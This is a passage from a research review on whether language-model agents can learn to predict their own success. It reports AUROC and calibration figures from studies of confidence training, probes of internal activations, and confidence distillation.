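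The AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to tell successes from failures. A control agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format had an AUROC of 0.708. The trained agents' confidence was also more useful for choosing which attempts to continue. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts?

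An agent's confidence can reflect how hard the task is, whether the attempt is going well, and how far the attempt has gone. To separate these effects, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compared the agent's average confidence between tasks, then its confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task. A stricter form of the second comparison used only confidence at the same step of each attempt.

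Most of the gain in ALFWorld came from recognizing hard tasks. Over the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks rose from 0.825 to 0.848–0.897, though only the largest gain was statistically significant. Within tasks, it was 0.606 before training and 0.585–0.661 afterwards. The within-task scores fell slightly on tasks where both the untrained and trained agents had mixed results, but there were only 7 to 13 such tasks and none of the changes was significant.

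The training method helps explain this result. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward for success is the same for all of them. The differences in reward then come mainly from confidence, so training favors the steps where the agent stated a lower probability of success, including the first step. The agent can learn from this that it usually fails at this kind of task. To learn which attempts will fail, it needs tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, and the opening steps of those attempts may look almost the same.

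The change was already visible at the first action, before the environment had responded. In a test without randomness, the untrained agent's estimate at this point was exactly 50% for all 64 tasks. In the main test, training raised the AUROC at the first action from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. A forecast at the first action is close to what a buyer needs before assigning a task. All attempts at a task look alike at that stage, so the agent can predict success only by recognizing which tasks are hard.

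Training in TextWorld gave weak evidence that an agent can also learn to recognize failing attempts. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07. But across all tasks with mixed results, the trained agent scored only 0.506, where 0.5 is chance, and the control agent scored 0.517. The reward for confidence may therefore not have caused the improvement.

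### What a model's internal activity reveals

Training a model to state better probabilities is easier if it already contains information about its chances of success. There is good evidence that models contain some such information that they don't state, especially on factual questions.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of six open models after they had read a question but before they began to answer. For each question, this activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, then took the difference between the two averages. They scored each new question by how far its list lay in the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average.

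They fitted this predictor on trivia questions and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor that saw only the text of the question. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Question text | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
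| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.499 |

A predictor that used the models' internal activity predicted success better than their stated confidence did in 33 of 36 comparisons across the six models. The predictor had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of results, while the models had no training in stating their confidence. But the result is also encouraging for such training, because the models' internal activity contains information about success that they could learn to use.

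The predictor failed on word problems for every model, perhaps because it had learned only from trivia. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted predictors on mathematics instead and got AUROCs above 0.7 for several models. However, the predictors did worse when a model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible predictor recovered most of the loss, scoring 0.76. If a model's success depends on what it discovers while working, its activity beforehand can only partly predict that success. This limit should matter even more for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

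An agent's uncertainty about its choice of words can also predict success better than the confidence it states. In the recorded attempts from the October 2026 study, the untrained agent's uncertainty predicted success with AUROCs of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop, while its stated confidence barely predicted it in any of the three.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tried to improve predictions of success based on a model's activity before it answers. The method first fits a "teacher" that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's activity after answering. A second predictor then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from the activity before the answer. Once fitted, this second predictor needs only the question, and the language model itself doesn't change.

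The table shows average AUROCs for five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary predictor also uses activity from before the answer, but it learns directly from whether answers were right or wrong.

| Questions | Stated in advance | Ordinary predictor | Distilled predictor | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
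| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The teacher's probabilities may be easier to learn from than plain results because they distinguish a near-certain success from a lucky one. Kale also found that with 25 examples, distillation gave better calibration than ordinary fitting. But the teacher had learned from the full training set, so the distilled predictor indirectly used many more than 25 results.

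### New tasks and larger models

The gains from training partly carry over to new kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or mathematics and tested it on familiar and new kinds of questions. The table shows ECE, with the AUROC for the calibration reward in the last column.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward | AUROC |
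|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On new material, ordinary training left the model worse calibrated than it was before training, while training with the calibration reward cut the untrained model's calibration error roughly in half. The remaining expected calibration error (ECE) was still above 0.2, which is too high for a user to rely on the probabilities as stated.

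The advantage of training the model itself over using a separate predictor was also clearest on new material. On mathematics, a second model trained to judge the first one's answers reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the calibration reward. But when the training was on HotpotQA and the questions came from other datasets, the best such judge scored 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the calibration reward. Kale's distilled predictors, also separate from the model, worked on new datasets of the same kind but much less well when the subject changed, for example from facts to mathematics.

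There is little evidence on larger models. The October 2026 study repeated its live ALFWorld training with a 14-billion-parameter model, and AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent internal signal in their 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models have more internal signal to learn from, but they tested only one model of that size.

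Larger models have room to improve at predicting their own results. When Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chances of success before answering, their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.73 on logic but only 0.61 on factual questions and mathematics.
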